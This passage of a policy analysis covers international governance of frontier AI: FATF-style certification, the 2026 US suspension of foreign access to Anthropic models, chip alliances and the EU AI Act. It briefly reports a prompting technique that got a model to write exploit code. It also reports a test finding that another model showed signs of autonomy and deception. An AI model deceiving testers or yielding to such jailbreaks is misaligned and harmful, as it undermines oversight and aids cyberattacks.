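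- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, whose operators would account for every chip, guard models against theft, turn away unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model.

The thresholds for models and data centres fit together reasonably well. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a site with 1,000 chips needs about a month to train a model that requires a licence:

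10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

An operator could try to avoid the rule by linking two sites with 900 chips each, which would finish the same job in 16 days. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators also consider how close sites are and how fast their connections are.

Most small states could not staff a regulator for all this, but they could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on their behalf. They would then only have to punish violations themselves. This would cost less than building an agency, and foreigners might trust the results more. Hans Blix made a similar point when he led the IAEA, comparing its inspections to those of a lift company, which are more convincing than a sign saying that the building's owner has checked the lift.

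### How members would enforce the standard

Each member would pass a law admitting AI products only if their supply chains run entirely through certified states. Members would also refuse to sell advanced chips, and possibly models, to uncertified states. Certification would not guarantee a sale, since governments restrict chip exports for other reasons too. Existing groups that control missile and chemical technology exports have a "no undercut" rule, under which one member does not sell what another has refused to sell. An AI group could copy this rule.

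International penalties often fail because each state wants the others to bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues try to solve this by making enforcement a condition of certification. After a transition period, a state that kept trading freely with uncertified states could lose its own certificate. The trade limits would then apply automatically, and members who wanted to avoid them would have to organise to change the rules. But this stricter version would be harder to agree on, and if a large market left, others might follow.

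World trade law allows restrictions that protect life, health or national security. World Trade Organization panels may ask how important the goal is, how much the restriction contributes to it, how much trade it blocks, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think limits based on an agreed international standard would probably be allowed. The requirement that no milder measure be available looks hardest to meet if a ban covers every AI product from a country where only one company was careless, because members could have barred that company instead.

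The plan leaves open whether the IAIO would be a UN agency, an independent non-profit organisation or a partnership between governments and private groups. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. The IAIO could do something similar for AI and give other seats to technical experts, civil society and states without frontier developers. Outside states would then have more say than they have in FATF, but how much more would depend on the number of seats and the voting rules, which the plan does not specify.

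### What the plan takes from aviation and shipping

FATF's grey list works through the reactions of banks. Aviation and shipping provide a more direct penalty, which governments impose at the border.

| Body | What it assesses | What can happen to a state that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well a state oversees aviation | Other states may bar its airlines |
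| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Whether a state follows shipping standards | Ports may detain its ships or turn them away |
| FATF | A state's laws against illicit finance, and their results | Banks may pull back; for blacklisted states, governments apply special measures |
| IAIO (proposed) | How well a state regulates frontier AI | Members would refuse its AI products and withhold chips |

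ICAO and the IMO leave enforcement to individual countries. The American aviation regulator checks whether other countries' oversight of their airlines meets ICAO's standards, and can ban airlines from countries that fall short. A well-run airline can therefore lose its American routes because its government's inspectors are poor. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's standards. ICAO and the IMO also help states to improve. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

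Trager and colleagues cite the record of these bodies as grounds for optimism. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft and engines must explain much of this improvement. Trager and colleagues also note that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. They also cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties were more likely to achieve their aims when they included enforcement through trade or finance. However, governments may agree to such provisions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

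Officials can check where an aircraft came from when it lands, but a customer can use an AI model over the internet without anything passing through a border post. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that the rules for controlling it would have to develop further.

### Wagman's case for finance, and the Hiroshima proposal

Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. Wagman chaired FATF's risk group, headed Israel's authority against money laundering, and later founded the company Integria AI. State programmes built nuclear weapons, and others could identify their facilities and verify their tests. Advanced AI is developed by private companies on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. These companies are more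 like banks, which compete across borders and share risks that no single bank can contain.

Wagman's plan starts with broad commitments on the risks that nearly everyone recognizes. Governments would turn these into criteria based on results, because detailed technical rules "will be obsolete within months". Panels of public and private experts would then assess states and companies. Those that met the criteria would gain trust and market access, and the rest would face rising costs. The United States and China would need an understanding with each other, since neither will hold back its own companies while the other's are free to race ahead. But Wagman thinks only a wider group such as the G20 could keep up the pressure.

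Wagman's proposal is less detailed than the IAIO plan. It does not say who would impose the costs, or how to stop private experts from going easy on their own industry. The best evidence for the proposal is FATF's cryptocurrency framework, which Wagman helped to shape and which more than 120 countries have adopted. The framework shows that a standard-setter can respond to a new technology and have its rules adopted widely, but not how many of those countries enforce them.

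Shankar's earlier paper, *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, proposed turning the G7's Hiroshima AI Process into something like FATF. The G7 launched the process in May 2023 and that October published principles and a code of conduct for organisations working with advanced AI. Shankar points out that FATF also began with the G7 and later admitted China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Under the proposal, national AI safety institutes would serve as the equivalent of financial intelligence units, the government offices that investigate suspicious payments. Regional bodies would adapt the global standards to local risks.

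Shankar admits that FATF's lists would not transfer easily to AI, because a bad mark for AI safety would not automatically reduce the money flowing into a country. The G7 could limit access to advanced models or cloud computing in countries it considered risky, but its members would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection. The G7 took a milder course that would not grade states. According to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), the OECD began developing a way to monitor the Hiroshima code, but only for organisations that choose to adopt it.

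### Two invented states

The penalties in the IAIO plan would affect some states far more than others. Take two invented countries, Aravia and Belmara, each with a GDP of $100 billion. Aravia hosts a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, which earns $3 billion a year from foreign AI companies. Belmara has no large data centre. Its hospitals, schools and businesses spend $50 million a year on access to models run abroad, and a few small firms export $20 million of software built on those models.

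Suppose that neither state is certified. Customers of Aravia's data centre can no longer sell anything trained or run there to member states. If 90% of the data centre's revenue depends on those markets, it loses $2.7 billion a year as customers leave. Much of this money would have gone abroad, to chipmakers and foreign owners. If 40 cents of each dollar would have stayed in Aravia as wages, taxes, profits and payments for power, the country loses about $1.1 billion a year, or 1.1% of GDP.

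A ban only on chip sales would work more slowly. If chips last five years and a fifth of them need replacing each year, the data centre's revenue would fall by $600 million a year until it closed. Aravia would have time to negotiate or look for another supplier.

Belmara's loss depends on how the import rule is worded. Trager and colleagues at one point describe a rule based on where the AI was trained. Belmara's software would pass, because its firms use models trained in certified states. Elsewhere they require the whole supply chain to run through certified states, which would shut out Belmara's $20 million of software. Even then, Aravia's loss is more than fifty times larger. The chip ban has no effect on Belmara today, though it would matter if the country wanted its own data centre.

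| If members … | Aravia, the host | Belmara, the user |
|---|---|---|
| refuse AI products | Loses about $1.1 billion a year | Loses nothing, or up to $20 million a year |
| stop selling chips | Loses its data centre over five years | Loses nothing now |
| withhold models | Loses its own access to models as well | Loses $50 million to $150 million a year |

Only losing the models themselves would seriously hurt Belmara. If each dollar it spends on them produces four dollars of value, it gains $150 million a year after paying for access. If it could replace two-thirds of that use with open-weight models, it would still lose $50 million a year.

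Certification is clearly worthwhile for Aravia, even if a proper regulator costs $40 million a year. Belmara might need only a short law and a small office costing $2 million a year, but under the narrow import rule it would get no financial return from them. Trager and colleagues would say that Belmara still gains protection from unsafe AI. Ho and colleagues similarly observe that many states outside FATF adopt its standards because they think the standards serve their own interests.

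This imbalance is partly an advantage for safety. Frontier training could take place in Aravia, so the penalty is strongest where it is most needed. The main risk from Belmara is that someone there might misuse a model, and trade limits would do little to prevent that. Members could force Belmara to comply by withholding models, but that would deprive its hospitals and schools of useful tools because its parliament had not regulated data centres that the country doesn't have.

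A body that concentrated on hosts would also have an easier job than FATF, because only a limited number of states host large AI data centres. In her chapter on finance in the Microsoft collection, Christina Parajon Skinner explains that FATF has struggled more than the Basel Committee to secure compliance, partly because money laundering happens in many more places than those with large international banks. The governments of those places differ widely in capacity and willingness, so FATF has had to offer flexibility to keep them involved. An AI body would face the same problem if small clusters of chips became powerful enough to train dangerous models.

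### Who would play the part of the banks?

Banks act on FATF's lists partly to protect themselves, since a suspicious client can bring them a large fine. The closest equivalents in AI are chipmakers and cloud companies. But a cloud company, which rents out computing power, earns money by serving a developer in an uncertified state unless a law forbids it. Member governments would therefore have to order these companies to refuse the business. This makes the AI version more openly coercive than FATF's grey list and more dependent on governments staying committed.

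Proponents can reply that AI has fewer gatekeepers than finance. Ho and colleagues note that a few countries hold most of the cloud industry and the chip supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to make cloud companies check their customers, as banks do, and report who is behind each customer and how it plans to use the computing power. Developers might respond by dividing a training run among several providers, much as criminals split a large payment to stay below a reporting limit.

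The larger gap is computing power that its owner uses directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that financial rules work through banks, but a company with its own data centre needs no intermediary. The IAIO plan would require that data centre to have a licence too, but only the host government could enforce this. If that government itself breaks the rules, other states can refuse to sell it more chips but cannot switch off the ones it already has.

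### What outsiders could see

Large data centres are easier to find than dirty money. Scholefield and colleagues list satellite and infrared images, electricity use, customs records and financial intelligence as ways to locate them and trace their hardware. For large training runs, AI resembles the nuclear case more than Wagman suggests, because the facilities can be identified. Outsiders would still struggle to find out what happens inside, such as whether a developer tested a model properly or ignored a bad result.

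The everyday use of models is much closer to finance, because it consists of huge numbers of small transactions, most of them harmless, spread across many providers. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers payment monitoring the closest parallel, and adds that it withstands evasion only because states coordinate. They do this through FATF and the Egmont Group, a network of financial intelligence units. AI has no network of comparable reach, so a customer turned away by one provider could try another abroad.

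FATF cannot watch every payment either, so proponents could fairly say that an AI body should not have to meet a higher standard. An AI evaluator could ask how many licences a regulator refused and what it did after an incident, but it would find it as hard as FATF does to detect states that comply only on paper.

### Nothing settled to assess against

FATF can grade a state because its members have agreed on forty recommendations and a method for checking them. For frontier AI, even the threshold at which rules should apply is in dispute. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international rules that would start at 10²¹ operations and others that would start at 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. Certifying a state would also give little assurance about the safety of the models built there, since tests cannot yet show that a model is safe.

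Trager and colleagues reply that the IAIO would certify a system of oversight. Inspectors can check whether a state has a licensing law, a competent agency and real penalties without settling every question about testing. This is a reasonable answer, and some attempts to grade states this way already exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers by their rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The top tier requires oversight, limits on what agents may do, traceable behaviour and signs that regulators have acted. However, a country can reach the middle tier just by having policy arrangements for agents, so a government could earn a respectable grade without any sign that its regulators have acted.

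Secrecy makes agreement harder still, because some useful standards would depend on knowledge that frontier companies and their governments do not want to share. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could consider a standard that a state recommends without explaining the technical reasons. Aravia and Belmara might then have to apply a rule without being allowed to see its justification. That would put them in a worse position than outside states are in under FATF, since anyone can read the arguments for checking a bank customer's identity.

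### Standards that age faster than evaluations

FATF's current round of evaluations will last nearly six years. At the rate Ho and colleagues cite, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance would fall about a thousandfold in that time, from $100 million to $100,000. A state could pass its evaluation with rules for ten large companies and have hundreds of capable developers before the evaluators returned. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion that regulators revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, far faster than most parliaments can pass a law.

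Wagman proposes setting the desired results and leaving the methods open. A rule that developers must prevent their models from helping to make a biological weapon will not become obsolete when training gets cheaper. But success is hard to measure, since a country that has had no AI disaster may be careful or merely lucky. To tell the difference, the panels would have to examine tests and security measures, which would bring back the technical detail Wagman wants to avoid.

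Trager and colleagues would keep the technical thresholds but let the IAIO update them quickly, perhaps by making it a private or partly private body. National laws could leave the exact figure to a regulator, so that parliaments need not vote on each change. This would work for a number such as 10²⁴, but a small state's obligations could then grow after it joined without a new vote in its parliament. Skinner already sees weak accountability as a limitation of the financial bodies, whose standards often become national law although no legislature helped to write them. Lawmakers are more likely to question stricter standards.

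### Could a frontier state lose its certificate?

FATF has never grey-listed a G7 country, and an AI body would probably find it even harder to act against the states with frontier developers. If the IAIO withdrew the American certificate, every other member would have to stop importing American AI products. Companies in those countries would lose tools they use every day, so their governments would have a strong reason to overlook an American failure to meet the standards. The states with the most advanced AI might also hold reserved seats on the board that decides whether to withdraw a certificate.

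Requiring members to enforce the trade limits is meant to help here, because the penalties would follow automatically once a state lost its certificate. But someone would still have to decide to withdraw the certificate, and the political pressure would shift to that decision. Trager and colleagues also expect some frontier states to assess other countries themselves, as the United States does in aviation. This would give the strongest states another way to judge weaker ones, which would gain no similar power in return.

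Wagman's approach is more promising on this point. China and the United States each have good reason to complain about the other's lax controls, so an understanding between them might restrain both. They could also agree to exempt each other and apply the rules only to other states.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of countries could begin without waiting for every country to agree. Ho and colleagues warn that such groups decide faster but may find it harder to recruit other countries later. A group without the United States would lose much of its power over chips, and the US government rejected global governance of AI in February 2026. The members could still refuse AI products from uncertified states, but that would matter only if their combined market was too large for developers to give up.

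## Limits on foreign access to AI models and chips in 2026

Trager and colleagues want governments to withhold chips, and perhaps models, from states that fail to regulate frontier AI. In June 2026 the United States withheld two frontier models from all foreigners, and for two weeks almost nobody could use them. American officials were responding to a security scare, and other governments could not have restored their citizens' access by passing a law. The case shows that a supplier of frontier AI has great power over other states, but that this power does little for safety standards unless someone has told those states what they must do.

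### The June suspension

Access to the strongest models was already selective. Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and since April the company had offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to repair their own systems. In May Semafor reported that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access to the model. Three Japanese banks had reportedly obtained it after the American Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister.

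On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* reports that on the same day Anthropic opened Glasswing to European bodies, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A week later the company released a new model in two versions. The general public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer.

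On Friday 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and complains that it gave no details of the security concern.

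The order covered only foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirms this, and LBC quotes Amazon's cloud division as saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* mentions only "a broad range of foreign users" losing access.

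The scare began when researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic says it then ran the same exploit test on eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the demonstration. If so, foreigners could get elsewhere whatever the order kept from them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, though it also says the Commerce Department's own testers judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

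G7 leaders met at Evian in France the following week. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes talks with Lutnick, on the margins of the opening dinner, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. Al Majalla's description of this as a summit compromise seems too strong, since diplomats expected no statement on the exemptions and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found nothing conclusive in the leaders' meeting with AI executives. Meanwhile, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries called for an end to the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

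Americans regained access first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI announced the same day that, at the government's request, it would limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

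ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went back only to American organisations with federal approval. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that lifting the restrictions restored Europe's access, but a European Commission spokesman quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) was still looking forward to more talks with Anthropic about getting Mythos. The legal ban had ended, but the Europeans still lacked the model for the time being.

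The US attached conditions when it lifted the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three from a letter by Lutnick: Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these conditions or circumstances changed.

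### Who gets a new model early

Under the June executive order, developers may offer a new model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Until then, companies had chosen their own early users. In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for finding and fixing software flaws. Unnamed sources told CNBC that the White House would now approve which organisations received new models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied this, saying the decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Companies may formally have the final say, but they have good reason to ask the government first after seeing Commerce shut down a rival's product.

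The administration finished its framework for the review in August and showed it to selected companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open-weight models. During the review, the developer limits its own employees' access, keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it.

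The White House decided not to publish the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the tests of cyber capability are classified. Companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document. Even a state that obtained a copy would not find a process for reporting real-world incidents to the public, which is one of the four main safety practices. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) connects this gap with the Hugging Face break-in.

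In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. American firms knew little more. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the whitelist as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, had already told Fortune (2026) that the country was running an informal licensing system "with no consistent rules".

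Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced government testing bodies, helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that by late September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute did. If the American review takes most of the 30 days, British testers will have little time to find faults before release. Even a state as experienced as Britain would then depend on Washington's timetable to make the independent checks that a serious safety standard would require.

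The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The latest federal step is the December agreement with six companies, covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement does not settle which foreigners may use a new model, or when.

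### Why the pressure spread no standards

Washington did get safety commitments from Anthropic out of the June suspension. Within 18 days the company had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It promised the government earlier access to models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The early access and misuse warnings resemble pre-release testing and incident reporting, which outside states might want. But Anthropic made these promises to the American government, and other governments got no right to see the test results or the warnings. Users in other countries got the stricter filter, which also refuses more harmless requests.

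By Simmons and colleagues' definition, this was not coercion of other states, because the US government asked nothing of governments such as those of France or Kenya. But those states clearly had the kind of dependence that coercion relies on, since one letter to one company was enough to affect users everywhere.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 law as the most likely basis for the directive. The law lets the Commerce Department inform a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking machines to China, but never one so broad. The letters work quickly in an emergency, but Commerce does not publish them, so a foreign parliament cannot read the rule and adopt it.

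FATF's lists have three features that the American measures lack.

| | FATF grey list | Order of 12 June | US early-access programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Forty recommendations and a method for grading them | None; the letter was private | None; the framework is secret and the cyber tests are classified |
| A way for a state to qualify | Pass an evaluation | None, because the test was nationality | Unknown |
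| A way back in | Finish an action plan and pass an on-site visit | Talks between Anthropic and the government | No known appeal |

Belmara, the invented user state, shows what these gaps do to a government's incentives. It would lose $50 million a year if it had to fall back on open-weight models, against $2 million for a short law and a small office. Suppose Washington made access conditional on such a law:

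expected gain = (chance of access with the law − chance without it) × $50 million

If the criteria are public and the law raises Belmara's chance of access from 20% to 90%, the expected gain is $35 million, and officials would readily pass it. If the criteria are secret, officials have to guess, and they might estimate that the law would raise the chance by only two percentage points. The expected gain would then be $1 million, and they would not pass it. The models are worth the same to Belmara in both cases, so its dependence on them leads to a law only when its officials know what to pass.

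A way to regain access matters too, though less in this example. If American officials cut Belmara off half the time for reasons unrelated to its law, the expected gain under public criteria would fall to $17.5 million, still well above the cost of complying. But a state that had to spend $20 million on real inspectors would then expect to lose money by complying.

American officials have a reasonable argument for keeping their tests of AI models secret. If they published the exact test that marks a model as dangerous, a developer could tune its model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state would learn what American testers look for. That argument doesn't apply to the conditions that countries must meet for access, which a government can describe in public without telling anyone how to attack a power grid. These conditions could include laws against chip theft, secure data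 centres or a duty to report incidents.

Some outside states would accept conditions if they helped to set them. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process so that they apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". According to the German Marshall Fund, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called at Evian for an American-led coalition with binding safety rules, arranged access to advanced models and chip controls against adversaries. Such a coalition would tie access to safety, which the June order did not do. But it was only a proposal, and the United States would presumably write most of the rules.

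### Chips and supply-chain pacts

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule on "AI diffusion" that sorted countries into tiers and capped chip sales to most of them. Data-centre operators, including those in middle-tier countries, could qualify for more chips by meeting published standards. These covered the security of chips and models, but not testing models for dangerous abilities. According to Just Security, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled innovation.

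The terms visible since then come from deals with particular partners, such as the one behind G42's controls in the Emirates. Under its trade agreement with the United States, the EU is to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. This is a commercial condition unrelated to safety. Al Majalla describes the American approach as conditional access, in which Washington decides who gets the technology, on what terms and for which uses. Such a deal can be strict, as G42's is, but the next country may be offered different terms.

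Pax Silica, the broadest American grouping in this area, is a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. Seven countries signed it in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India learned in January that it would be invited, and signed in February on the last day of its own AI summit (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank.

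Joining Pax Silica commits a state to little, since the European Commission confirmed, after consulting the State Department, that the declaration is not legally binding. France and several other countries still wanted to know whether it might limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls. Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026) reports that the EU's member states approved joining on 3 June, without discussion, so the cut-off nine days later cannot have caused their decision. The Commission signed on 25 June, while Mythos 5 was still closed to Europeans. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects that the European Parliament never debated the decision and that nobody published an assessment of its effects.

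Pax Silica also has a declaration on AI policy. Nearly three dozen countries signed it in June, committing themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). ITIF counts 35 signatories by August for what appears to be the same text. Estonia signed it and became an observer of the wider initiative, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). As an EU member, Estonia must still apply the AI Act. If a signatory with no AI law later wants one, its ministers may have to explain why they are departing from this political commitment. The declaration spread an American position to 35 states within months, but that position opposes strict rules.

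In November the United States and eight partners reached a narrower agreement. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, relaying the Financial Times, describes an effort to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China. Despite the accord's name, it should not count as a safety standard, because its reported aims include no duty to test models, audit developers or report incidents.

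### China's draft export controls

China can also restrict foreign access to its AI technology, and on 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

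The draft therefore affects different states from those the June order hit. Belmara, which reaches models over the internet, would be unaffected. If Aravia, the invented host state, wanted to run a restricted Chinese model in its own data centre, the centre's operator would need to deal with Beijing. China has also been more open about procedure. It published its list in draft, so a foreign buyer can at least find out whether the rules apply to a product. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until a final version takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance.

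But the draft, like the American order, controls the supplier and the technology, so Aravia could not win easier terms by adopting an audit law. A state that turned to Chinese suppliers after June to escape American pressure now has reason to wonder how long those suppliers will be dependable, at least for anything not already open.

### Comply or leave?

When a supplier proved unreliable in 2026, governments mostly tried to keep it while preparing to depend on it less. This is not direct evidence of whether other states would have adopted safety rules, because nobody asked them to.

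European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch". French President Emmanuel Macron asked for wider access to Mythos. The European Commission wanted the model and sent a delegation to Washington, but its spokesman said that European law was "not up for negotiation". A. J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the AI company Cohere, told Axios that the general conclusion among governments was to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't".

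Some work on home-grown models began before June, so the suspension does not explain all of it. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, dates from February, and RUSI lists other regional efforts in South-East Asia, Africa, India and the Gulf. It also mentions a group of companies, including the defence firms BAE Systems and Babcock, that plans a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to move sensitive national security data to home-grown systems and leave commercial users on American ones. It cites French and German intelligence agencies that dropped the American firm Palantir. Palantir supplied data-analysis software, which is much easier to replace than Mythos.

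Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, whose starting point is Sweden, have the most developed plan for leaving. Under their plan, countries that cannot build a frontier model alone would pool computing power, energy, data and researchers, starting with a small group that shares costs and decisions. Until recently, such a group would have needed one data centre with more electricity than any European site can supply. Newer distributed training methods let data centres in several countries train the same model, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive of these methods at the scale of the largest frontier models.

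Europe has only about a tenth of the AI computing power that operates in the United States, and distributed training would not add to it. If an American developer trained a model on 3% of American capacity, a European partnership would need 30% of Europe's capacity to do the same in the same time, or 10% if it took three times as long. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a substantial gap to remain through 2030. The partnership would also still have to buy many of its chips from American companies, so its members would depend on American hardware instead of American models.

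Leaving is much easier for a small state, because it can download someone else's open-weight model. By mid-July Moonshot's Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" if America slowed itself down. The German Marshall Fund thinks Chinese models can already do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. America therefore gets most of its leverage from the few models that Washington restricts most tightly, and fairly little from those that hospitals, schools and businesses use every day.

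Allies also have leverage. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region controls over 65% of the world market, and several of these are outside the United States. The German Marshall Fund argues that export controls on frontier AI will fail without active help from Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. In return, these states could ask to help write the conditions. A state like Malawi could only accept the terms the larger states agreed on or use whatever open models were available.

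Pressure probably produces more compliance when the condition is clear and easy to meet, and when meeting it reliably ends the pressure, as the Belmara figures suggest. The suspension had none of these qualities, so the hedging that followed is better evidence of the effects of arbitrary cut-offs than of conditional access in general. FATF also had an advantage that no AI supplier has, because banks in a grey-listed country could not download a substitute for dollar accounts.

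Leaving would not necessarily be worse for safety. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that access alone gives a country no say in how a developer trains and tests its models. They cite Mythos 5, which Europeans had been keen to obtain. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found that it showed signs of autonomy and deception during cyber testing, without specific prompting. Members of a partnership would make training and testing decisions themselves and so become author states. They would also add another frontier developer to the race, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a multinational project is not automatically more careful. A partnership built in a hurry to escape a kill switch could easily treat thorough testing as a delay.

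## European rules and company safety practices that reach other countries through the market

In June 2026 the United States cut off foreign access to two frontier models without telling other governments what to do about safety. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is a public law that any government can read, and it applies to every company that sells AI in Europe, wherever the company is based.

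The Act can affect people in other countries even if their own governments do nothing. A developer that changes a model to satisfy European law may sell the same model everywhere, because that costs less than maintaining two. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) gave this pattern its name. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) distinguishes a *de facto* effect, in which companies change their behaviour while local law stays the same, from a *de jure* effect, in which other legislatures adopt the European rule.

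Bradford expects exporters that have paid to meet a European rule to lobby their own governments for the same rule, so that local rivals have to pay too. But Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, found that researchers had demonstrated this for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management. They thought a government was more likely to copy the AI Act because it traded heavily with Europe or considered the Act well made than because exporters lobbied for it.

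### What the Act requires of frontier developers

The Act's nearest equivalent to frontier AI is a general-purpose model with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this group, and the European Commission can designate others. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists the developers' duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must also address dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The required measures include testing the model by trying to make it misbehave, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

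The practical detail is in a separate code of practice, which the Commission received in July 2025 after nearly 1,000 participants helped draft it (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter lists the risks that developers should examine and covers "human uplift" testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

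The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) had 29 signatories by February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Signing is voluntary, but signatories will have less paperwork, and enforcement will focus on whether they keep to the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. Companies that do not sign must still obey the EU's AI Act, but can show compliance another way.

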